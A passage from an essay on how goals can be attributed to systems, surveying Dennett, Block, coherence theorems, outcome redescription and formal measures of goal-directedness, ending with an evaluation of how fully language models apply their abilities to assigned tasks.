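McCarthy also thought that philosophers overrated prediction. In his notes on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1990), he points out that someone could predict the paths of the planets perfectly and forever without knowing that energy and momentum are conserved. He adds that we also want general statements, such as "nothing I say will convince him that 2 + 2 = 5". When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, he thinks we explain more about the frog by saying that it wants to satisfy its hunger than by saying that it is after dark objects and has made no mistake.

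His *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) adds that concepts such as belief have meaning only in approximate theories, and that it is unfair to demand that they apply clearly in every possible state of the world. Engineers accept similar limits. The data sheet for a flip-flop, a component that stores one bit, describes its behavior only within certain bounds on voltage and timing. On this view, the thermostat wired to an air conditioner is operating outside the range in which its goal was a good description of its behavior.

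### A goal that no line of code states

In the 1970s Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program had said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who knew this could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency emerged from the way the program's parts worked together.

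Suppose a chess program scores positions partly by counting the squares its pieces can reach. A queen in the open can reach many squares, so the program will tend to bring her out early, even if its programmer never thought about queens. Someone might then say that the program really wants mobility rather than an early queen. We could test this by finding positions in which an early queen move would leave its pieces with fewer squares to reach, and seeing whether it makes the move. Reading the code would suggest which positions to try, but neither goal has to correspond to a particular line of code.

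The example supports the third premise, that a goal needs only to appear in the best interpretation of the behaviour. But as Tyler Millhouse has pointed out, if two algorithms give the same output, we cannot tell which one a system is running from the fact that a short description predicts its output accurately. For example, two programs may both sort lists alphabetically, one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring entries and the other by sorting each half and merging the halves. A model of either program predicts the output of both. If one model is shorter, it is the more economical choice whichever program is running.

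Timing the programs might tell them apart, but Millhouse objects that Dennett doesn't say how rich the data must be before we draw conclusions about what is real. We could also record the programs' inner states, but those states would then be part of the data rather than something we posit to explain it. Millhouse instead asks how hard it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as following a given pattern. If a short program can translate the machine's physical states into the steps of merging, the machine really does merge. By the same reasoning, the machine doesn't merge if the translation has to do most of the sorting itself.

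Dennett can accept all this about goals. He holds that Mary and the robot Sally have the same beliefs and desires even though Sally computes her answers differently. He would have a more serious problem if a system computed its answers so crudely that nobody would say it had goals.

### The right behaviour from the wrong insides

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in that time, so a large enough team could in principle list every string in which one party's remarks make sense throughout. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one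 of them. It can continue like this for an hour whatever the person types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine is equally a problem for a theory of goals. If Aunt Bertha wants the silly questions to stop, attributing that desire to the machine predicts its answers as well as it would predict hers. The pattern in the answers also passes Dennett's test for being real, because a description of Bertha is far shorter than the list of strings. But the desire seems to be Bertha's rather than the machine's, since the machine seems only to repeat what other people thought she would say.

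Block compares a lookup machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The man plays brilliantly without being any good at chess. Block adds in a note that the machine is unintelligent because all it does is look things up, not because it copies. It would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

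Nobody could build this machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, with a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that a merely conceivable machine can still refute a claim about what intelligence is, because such a claim has to hold for every possible machine.

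Dennett, who commented on an early version of the argument in 1978, responded by adding the condition that a system must produce its sensible answers without letting the number of possibilities it searches grow exponentially. Block regards this as a concession, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also thinks it creates a dilemma. If the system has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people may fail the test too. If it only has to delay that growth for long enough, some efficient variant of the table might pass.

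*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. If so, its behaviour cannot match an intelligent person's. But Block's argument seems sound if we grant that the behaviour does match, and it counts against the third premise. Prediction is still good evidence, because no machine could store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings without the infinitely divisible matter that Block speculates about. Any real machine that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

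Christopher Peacocke (1983) imagined a human body with no brain, linked by radio to a computer on Mars. The computer stores a table of what a typical person would do after each possible history of stimulation, and it makes the body do it. The body will go to the fridge for milk exactly as a thirsty person would, but it is hard to believe that it wants milk.

Dennett seems uneasy about such cases. Stich quotes him as allowing that discovering some people were "organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians" would upset our convictions about believers. Stich asks why it should. The puppets would be as predictable as ever, so on Dennett's account they would have beliefs and desires like anyone else. Dennett could answer that the goals belong to the larger system of puppet and controller. That answer is plausible if the controller is a living Martian with its own plans, but much less plausible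 if the controller is a lookup table.

According to *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, the philosopher Robert Williams holds that a subject has a core belief only if it is in a distinct, repeatable inner state that plays the role of a belief and to which the most rationalising interpretation assigns the right content. Block's table seems to have no such states. But the chess program has no distinct state for getting its queen out early either, so a similar requirement for goals would rule out both. To exclude the table but not the chess program, we would have to require less than one inner state per goal, perhaps only that the system works out its behaviour with limited memory and does not read it off a list.

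### Evidence of a goal, or all there is to it?

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but treats successful explanation from the intentional stance as evidence that a system has goals, not as what having goals consists in. Similarly, his driving licence indicates that he can drive, but his ability does not consist in having the licence. Physicists explain a great deal by assuming that gravity exists, and their success is evidence that it does. In the same way, if we cannot explain a system well without treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one. On this view, Block's table provides good but misleading evidence of goals, and anyone who opened the machine would discover this.

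List also asks whether an agent's mental states control its actions, which successful prediction alone does not show. A committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without the intention she would not have raised it, and with the intention she would also have raised it in similar circumstances. Her exact brain state is too specific to pass this test, because she would still have raised her arm if a few neurons had fired differently. List therefore counts the intention as the cause.

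Ladyman and the philosopher Don Ross go further in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) and apply one test of reality to everything, including electrons and goals. Roughly, a pattern is real if it supports predictions about new cases and no physically possible computer could get the same predictions from another pattern with less computation. This gives them an answer to Nozick that does not depend on human limits, because probably no physically possible computer could follow every particle on Wall Street.

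We can explain a thermostat's behaviour without the intentional stance, and List thinks the same is true of a chess computer. In his view, a rule that takes each position to exactly one next position explains the computer's behaviour equally well. This kind of explanation is convincing for the thermostat, whose rule fits on one line. But a chess rule that didn't use the program's scoring of positions would be an astronomically long table, much like Block's. List notes that if we need the scoring to define the rule, we may not have eliminated the computer's choices at all.

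He would credit an AI system with choices if it were so complex that explaining it without goals became practically infeasible. That infeasibility is weak evidence by itself, because the weather is also very hard to explain and attributing goals to it doesn't help. An explanation of the system in terms of goals also has to succeed.

List considers the objection that language models may answer inconsistently when different people ask or when the prompt is worded differently, which would suggest that no stable beliefs or desires lie behind the answers. He sides with the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who consider it largely an empirical matter whether these systems have beliefs, since representing the world accurately could help a model predict text. The objection is also weaker when two wordings present different choices, since a model that answers them differently has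 not contradicted itself.

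## Why does coherence depend on how outcomes are described?

Two choices contradict each other only if they are choices between the same things. An observer therefore has to decide which differences between outcomes count before testing a system for coherence, and whether the system turns out to be coherent can depend entirely on that decision.

### A round trip

A traveller in Amsterdam pays €100 to fly to Berlin, €100 to fly on to Copenhagen, and €100 to fly back to Amsterdam. She could have stayed in each city for free. If we describe the outcomes as cities, she prefers Berlin to Amsterdam, Copenhagen to Berlin and Amsterdam to Copenhagen. These preferences form the cycle of the money pump, and acting on them has left her €300 poorer.

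If the outcomes are journeys, as they might be for a tourist, the cycle disappears. She first preferred Amsterdam–Berlin to staying at home, then Amsterdam–Berlin–Copenhagen to stopping in Berlin, and finally the full circuit to stopping in Copenhagen. These are four different outcomes, and the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 rank them consistently.

An intermediate description takes an outcome to be the cities she has seen so far and the city she is in now. One paid circuit can then be coherent, because the first two flights each add a city and the third takes her home. A second circuit adds no new cities, so paying for it would put her in a cycle again. Describing outcomes as journeys would allow even a hundred paid circuits, because each one makes the journey longer, and she might prefer the longer journey.

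### Every policy maximises something

The same move works for any behaviour at all. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018). Take any policy that fixes one action after each history h, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over ten steps the policy scores 10, and anything that departs from it scores less. One can also assign a utility of 1 to each whole history in which every action fits the policy, and 0 to the rest. The policy produces a history worth 1 whatever chance events occur, so it maximizes expected utility. If a policy sometimes acts at random, every action it might take has to count as fitting. It still gets the maximum, but so do other policies.

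This utility function only restates the policy, so it is no shorter than the policy and adds no predictions. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise expected utility, and nobody can money-pump either of them, but neither seems to want anything.

Shah was responding to an argument that advanced AI would be dangerous. According to this argument, people would see no incoherence in a system much smarter than they are, so it would look like an expected-utility maximiser, and such maximisers pursue goals in dangerous ways. Shah accepts that the system would look like a maximiser but denies that it must therefore have goals. He does expect a system that explicitly represents a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple.

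The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem rules out more behavior if outcomes are states of the world at a single moment. But such states leave out things people care about. A widow may want her husband's own ring rather than an exact replica, though the two rings differ only in their history. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would depend only on momentary states either.

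Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that behaviour can be rationalised as coherent without being coherent given what the agent actually wants and believes. If the traveller dislikes flying and only wants to live in the nicest city, she has wasted €300, even if her choices fit some utility function over journeys. This seems right about people, who can often say what they wanted. It is less help to someone who follows Dennett and takes an agent's goals to be whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns. That observer can't use the agent's goals to decide how to describe the outcomes, because the observer is still trying to work out what those goals are.

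### When do two outcomes count as different?

Philosophers ran into this problem when asking whether people's preferences are rational. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, which Maurice can escape by treating staying at home as two different outcomes. He then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home as a coward last.

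Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, who cares only about the return on his investments, yet prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can copy Maurice's method by ranking "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" first and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" last. The same method removes any cycle, so if everyone may use it, transitivity rules out no preferences.

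Broome answers that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, but the name of the other share on offer presumably isn't. This rule creates a problem for people whom Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, calls moderate Humeans, after David Hume. They hold that no single preference is irrational and that only certain combinations are, but the rule requires them to say that some single preferences are irrational.

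Filipović thinks the rule is also circular. Suppose Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after refusing to climb one. To decide whether "home, feeling silly" is a separate outcome, we would already have to know whether the feeling is a good reason for a preference. Filipović suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that transitivity is required in some domains but not others.

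Redescribing outcomes can also preserve a rule by making it no longer apply to the case. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes the middle-sized of three pieces of cake, but when only the two smaller pieces are on the plate, she takes the smallest. This violates the basic condition that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. If we describe each option by what she takes and what she leaves for the next person, the two plates have no option in common, so the condition holds, but only trivially.

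They also examine a famous problem posed by the economist Maurice Allais, which involves chance. Allais thought a reasonable person might make both of these choices, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing | 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing |

No utility function over amounts of money allows both choices. The first choice requires 0.11 × u(100) to exceed 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second requires the reverse. But someone who ends up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed fortune may feel much worse than someone who expected to lose anyway. Let u(500) = 1, u(100) = 0.8 and u(0) = 0, and give "nothing, after turning down a guaranteed 100" a utility of −2. The rejected gamble in the first row then has an expected utility of 0.1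 + 0.712 − 0.02 = 0.792, just under the 0.8 for the guaranteed 100, so both choices maximize expected utility.

Redescribing the outcomes works for two choices taken by themselves. Baccelli and Mongin develop the idea using existing theories of regret and disappointment, and find that it can either keep the threatened axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. They recommend judging each redescription by the consequences of building it into a full theory.

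A forecaster can use a similar test without deciding which preferences are rational. If Maurice really minds being a coward, he should also choose other frightening outings over staying at home, and stay at home contentedly when a doctor forbids him to climb. Herb's distinction between two kinds of Fiat share yields no further predictions. The test only works if the forecaster settles how to describe the outcomes before seeing the new choices.

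### An imagined environment and a success signal

Shah's construction concerns only values. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) add beliefs in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and find that a system's behaviour still places very little restriction on the values and beliefs an observer may attribute to it. They imagine a theorist who knows the system's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, but doesn't look inside it.

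To attribute beliefs and a goal to a system, the theorist pairs its policy with an imagined environment. This environment receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings, perhaps at random. At every step it also produces a signal that the system can't see, either "success" or "nothing". The environment represents the system's beliefs about the world, which may be false, and the signal represents its goal. The theorist may attribute these beliefs and this goal if no other policy would have a better chance of at least one success in that environment.

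Every system has some interpretation under which its policy is optimal. In an environment where success is impossible, all policies do equally well, so all of them, including a rock's, are optimal.

A theorist might also require an environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that such an environment exists for every deterministic policy and for no other. A policy that acts at random is a mixture of deterministic policies, and its chance of success is an average of theirs. At least one of them must do at least as well as the average, so the random policy can't be the only optimal one.

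For a deterministic policy, a theorist can build an environment in which any departure from the policy lowers the chance of success. Suppose every sensor reading is always possible, and each action that follows the policy brings success with probability ½ until the system first departs from it, after which no action brings success. A system that always follows the policy will eventually succeed with probability 1. One that first departs at its fifth action has only four chances, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (½)⁴, or about 0.94.

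On this interpretation, a thermostat believes that one wrong flick of its switch would ruin everything. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such attributions would often be useful, but they admit that their framework can't yet rank them below more natural ones. They describe the result as a kind of "no-go theorem" for anyone hoping to recognise agents by some special feature of optimal behaviour. It certainly draws the line in the wrong place for that purpose, because some environment uniquely specifies the twitching robot's policy, but none does so for an animal that forages sensibly and varies its route at random.

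The result changes if the system has limited abilities. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver needs the second of two identical motorway exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability q each time, he takes the second exit with probability (1 − q) × q, which is highest, at ¼, when q = ½. The best policy for a driver with no memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit, and no other policy does as well, so here a goal does specify random behaviour. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits like these will also help explain why some attributions are better than others.

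### Acting as though success has not come

Beliefs have to change as new readings arrive. McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy remains optimal at the next step if the theorist updates the imagined environment by what they call "value-laden filtering". The theorist conditions on the system's last action and reading, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and also on the system not having succeeded yet, even if it probably has.

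In their example, a system has two chances to succeed, and a second success adds no value. It has a 0.9 probability of succeeding at the first step and entering environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. At the second step, action A succeeds in X and action B succeeds in Y, but the system can't tell which environment it is in. It should choose B, even though ordinary updating makes X much more likely. A can succeed only if the system has already succeeded, so it leaves the chance of at least one success at 0.9, while B raises it to 1. The system should therefore act as though it were certainly in Y. A castaway who has fired a flare at a passing ship is in much the same position. If the crew saw it, his next signal doesn't matter, so he should plan as though they didn't.

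The theorist can restore ordinary updating by redefining success as something that can happen only once. On this account, the system believes it is probably in X but has nothing more to gain there. Both accounts describe the same behaviour, so the beliefs the system appears to have depend partly on what the theorist counts as success.

Looking inside the system narrows the choice of interpretations. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assign a belief to each internal state of a machine. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' theorem gives, so a machine with only one internal state can have only beliefs that no input changes. Several interpretations may still meet this requirement, and the machine's model of the world may be wrong, because Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent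 but not necessarily correct.

### Variables that matter far away

Another way to restrict outcomes is to look for suitable variables in the world instead of in the agent. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that some coarse descriptions are natural because they carry the information that matters far away. Collisions in a box of gas soon scramble the details of where each molecule was. Someone predicting the gas's effect on a distant thermometer needs little more than its temperature, its volume and the amount of gas. If X is the full state of the box and Y is something far away, a good summary f(X) satisfies

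P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

so anyone who knows the summary gains nothing about Y from the remaining details. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most physical systems have small summaries of this kind, that many different observers would learn roughly the same ones, and that ordinary human concepts are mostly among them.

Restricting outcomes to such variables would block Shah's construction, because hardly anything in the distant world depends on whether a robot's past actions all fitted some arbitrary policy. The traveller's present city affects who can meet her for lunch and where her next flight must start, and her bank balance affects what she can buy. But the order in which she visited the cities soon makes little difference to anyone else. Her round trip is incoherent if outcomes are described only by her city and bank balance.

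Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have also worked out when two observers must agree on a variable. Suppose the observers divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions about them, but explain those predictions with different hidden variables. The first observer's variable accounts for everything the parts have in common, so the parts are independent once its value is known. The second observer's variable can be read off from any one part. Readings of it from two parts always agree, but they are also independent once the first variable is known. Independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so the first variable determines the second. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the observers differ only in what they call them. The bias of a bent coin is roughly such a variable for two long batches of tosses, because it can be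 estimated closely from either batch and nothing else connects them.

This is a better reason to call a variable non-arbitrary than its convenience. But the agreement depends on the observers starting with the same parts and the same predictions. An encrypted radio signal is noise to most listeners, while for someone with the key its exact bits may determine what happens a thousand miles away. An observer who divided the world into different parts, or cared about different distant events, could arrive at different summaries, so the summaries still depend partly on the observer's frame.

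Natural variables may also miss what a particular agent wants. It makes almost no difference to the rest of the world which of two identical rings the widow owns, but the distinction can explain why she turns down a perfect replica and pays a large reward for the original. It therefore seems better to treat natural variables as a default, and to add a finer distinction when it correctly predicts choices that the observer hasn't yet seen. The traveller's love of touring would be worth adding if it correctly predicted that she would turn down a refund for skipping Copenhagen, and then stay at home after one circuit.

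## How can one calculate whether a goal or a mechanism predicts behaviour better?

To test whether the traveller's love of touring helps to predict what she does, an observer needs a way to score predictions and something to compare the goal with. The observer can score predictions as for the frames of dots, by adding up log(1/p) for each event, where p is the probability the description gave to that event. The description with the lowest total predicts best. The comparison is harder to choose, because a goal can predict behaviour much better than guessing and still be no better than a simple mechanical rule.

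### Devices and agents

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare goals with mechanical rules as ways to describe a system. An observer can treat the system as a "device", with a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, or as an "agent", with a utility function it tries to maximise. They present devices as a formal version of the physical stance and leave out the design stance. But a rule such as "turn when there is a wall ahead" contains no physics and seems closer to a design description.

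The observer doesn't know in advance which device the system might be, so he averages over many. Let d(y | x) be the probability that device d gives to the outputs y when the inputs are x, and let w(d) be the weight the observer gives that device beforehand. The probability of the outputs, if the system is some device or other, is

D = Σ w(d) × d(y | x).

A second average, G, does the same for agents with different goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

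P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

In the most general version, the devices include every rule a computer could follow, and a rule that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Short rules therefore start with more weight, and longer ones must predict better to make up the difference.

Each agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over all values of ε. Suppose there are four possible goals and four possible moves, and a system makes the single best move for one goal ten times in a row. Averaging (1 − ε)¹⁰ over ε gives 1/11, and multiplying by a weight of 1/4 for the goal gives a probability of 1/44. Describing the moves this way takes ln 44, or about 3.8 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Describing them as random guesses would take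 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9 nats.

Orseau and colleagues compared the two kinds of description on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each description gets a score in nats, and lower is better. The device description assumes that the triangle reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are nearly 300 trillion fixed rules. The observer learns the rule by watching the triangle move. A move adds ln 4 to the score the first time a situation comes up, and less each time the triangle makes the same move there again. The agent description assumes that the triangle's goal is to reach one of the balloons.

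| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Switching goals on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 if it may switch, 92.1 if not |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A gap of 6.85 nats on the way to the magenta balloon means odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The triangle still counts as having a goal even though it moved quite inefficiently, taking 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough.

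A short rule about turning predicts the path of the wall-following triangle well. An observer might instead say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four candidate goals. The agent's score of 45.6 shows that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon, but not how well another goal would have predicted its path.

For the path with a change of goal, the result depends on whether the observer allows agents to switch goals. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the device hypothesis predicts the path much better, but if they may switch, the agent hypothesis predicts it better by 34 nats. Switching still carries a penalty, because the observer gives a switch at step t a probability of only 1/(t + 1). A switch at step 20 lowers the log-probability of the path by around 4.4 nats, including the choice of the next goal, while guessing a move lowers it by only 1.4.

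Bayes' rule gives a 92 per cent probability that the random path came from a device. But describing the 100 moves as random guesses takes 138.6 nats, fewer than either the goal or the device description, so neither pattern is real by Dennett's test. The 92 per cent means only that the device describes the path better than the goal does.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss some of Dennett's own examples informally. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't predict its curved path, so physics predicts its behaviour better, while the thermostat is again a borderline case. Their most interesting case is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go. This network plays at a high level even though it proposes a move directly from the position, without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of seemingly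 arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words. So a system that plans nothing explicitly can still be easiest to describe by its goal.

But those few words don't tell anyone which move wins. The forecaster has to work that out, and the score doesn't count the computation this takes. Orseau and colleagues notice that under some priors this could make everything look like an agent, and suggest doubling the number of bits counted for stating a utility function to compensate. The score is also harder to calculate in practice for go. In the grid they could calculate the best move from every square, but nobody can do this for go, so nobody can calculate the network's score as an agent in the same way.

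### Goals and chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the goal with chance instead of with a device. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better than random guessing an observer predicts a system's behaviour by supposing that the system pursues a given utility function.

A utility function by itself predicts only perfect behaviour, and most systems that pursue goals make mistakes. For each level of success a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches it. This builds in no assumptions about the system beyond how well it does. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

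π_β(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b, s)),

where EU(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions b. If β is zero the policy is random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. The measure uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)].

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over what the system actually does.

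Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each equally often, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. With β = ln 2, the policy goes towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behaviour. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, while random guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

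A mouse that always turned left would find the cheese half the time and score zero. Its behaviour would be perfectly predictable, but supposing that it wants cheese wouldn't help to predict it.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by a number other than zero, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. It should, since the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. Doubling the utilities, for example, halves the best β. They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect, and that the highest possible score is the sum of ln n over all its decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each one. A system reaches this maximum if its policy is the only optimal one. Ten choices between two actions can therefore yield up to 6.9 nats, ten times as much as one choice. Scores on long and short tasks are hard to compare because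 the score measures an amount of evidence, which can grow with the number of decisions.

Because the best β may be negative, a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese, and one that never gets the cheese scores 0.69. The defence is that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. An observer who dislikes this result can make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention this adjustment but don't adopt it.

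An observer often suspects that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. For instance, they might suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' tastes, but not know in which direction. The measure is then the highest score for any utility function in some class. For the mouse, the search is trivial because any utility function over getting cheese amounts to liking it, disliking it or not caring. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network as the utility function and adjust it, together with β, to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the measure.

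They tested both versions in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. When the target was a single square, an optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. When the target covered four squares, it scored 18.9, because more policies can reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The search over utility functions gave about 34 and 35 in the two cases. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

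Random mistakes lowered the score sharply. A policy with 10 per cent random moves scored only 2.4 for the true reward, though the search still found a utility function for which it scored 26.1. The score for the true reward was probably low because the most random policy at a given level of success makes its mistakes where they do little harm, while the tested policy was just as likely to make one beside the cliff as anywhere else. So a low score can mean that a system's mistakes are distributed differently from those of the most random policy.

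The score also depends on which outcomes are considered. By Shah's construction, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility may depend on the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards other variables, such as where the agent ends up. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. Leaving variables out is also risky, because a system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to record.

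Chance is also an easy baseline to beat. A thermostat in an ordinary room can get the highest score that its two actions allow, because random switching would control the temperature badly. A one-line rule predicts the thermostat just as well as the goal does, but the measure doesn't include that comparison. A high score therefore shows that a goal predicts behaviour better than chance, and only a comparison like the one between devices and agents can show that it predicts better than a mechanism.

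### Changing what the actions do

A good score doesn't distinguish ends from means either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must score at least as well for the nearer outcome. A system that seems to be aiming at an outcome next week will therefore also seem to be aiming at the intermediate outcome tomorrow.

An experimenter may be able to tell the difference by changing the environment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and can set off left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way with probability 0.25. Setting off right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 ×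 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way with probability 0.75, setting off right succeeds with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the ice will then set off left.

The experimenter can then arrange for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that changes one part of the world at a time, holds the rest fixed and records which decision rules change. They prove that the algorithm identifies decisions and goals correctly, assuming that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make every change required.

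They object to the method of Orseau and colleagues for two reasons. First, when a system makes a single choice between two actions, a record of its behaviour is already about as short as any description of it, so there is nothing to compress. Second, one can't rule out accidents just by recording what a system does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, which makes it optimal for stopping the water, but it fails the causal test because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

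The thermostat wired to an air conditioner also fails, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They make a similar argument about policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Training in a different world would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy usually can't adapt.

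They therefore disagree with Orseau and colleagues about AlphaGo's policy network. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the trained network would presumably keep playing for more territory. Wanting to win is the simplest description of the network only while the rules stay the same. The causal test is a better guide to what a system will do after a change, but the comparison with a device is enough for someone who expects no change and only wants to predict the next game.

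MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal test requires the experimenter to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and others as ordinary events, such as a particular slip. The definition doesn't specify how to decide between the two labels. They show that the algorithm finds an agent in one version of a mouse example but not in another, although the two versions describe essentially the same causes and differ only in their labels.

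### Lack of ability, false beliefs and lack of effort

Both ε and β combine every reason for falling short into one number. But a system may do badly because it is incapable, misinformed or not trying, and only the last suggests that the goal is weak.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability. They ask how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it has been given:

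GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random choices, and R* is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. If random choices build towers averaging 15 cm, the model averages 17 cm, and it would average 18 cm with full use of its abilities, then GD is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

Everitt and colleagues estimate R* by testing each ability separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. The model can measure each block any number of times. They first ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record how far off it is. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. A model that measures badly can therefore still score 1 if it builds as tall a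 tower as its measurements allow.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since overtaken by much stronger ones. Most scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

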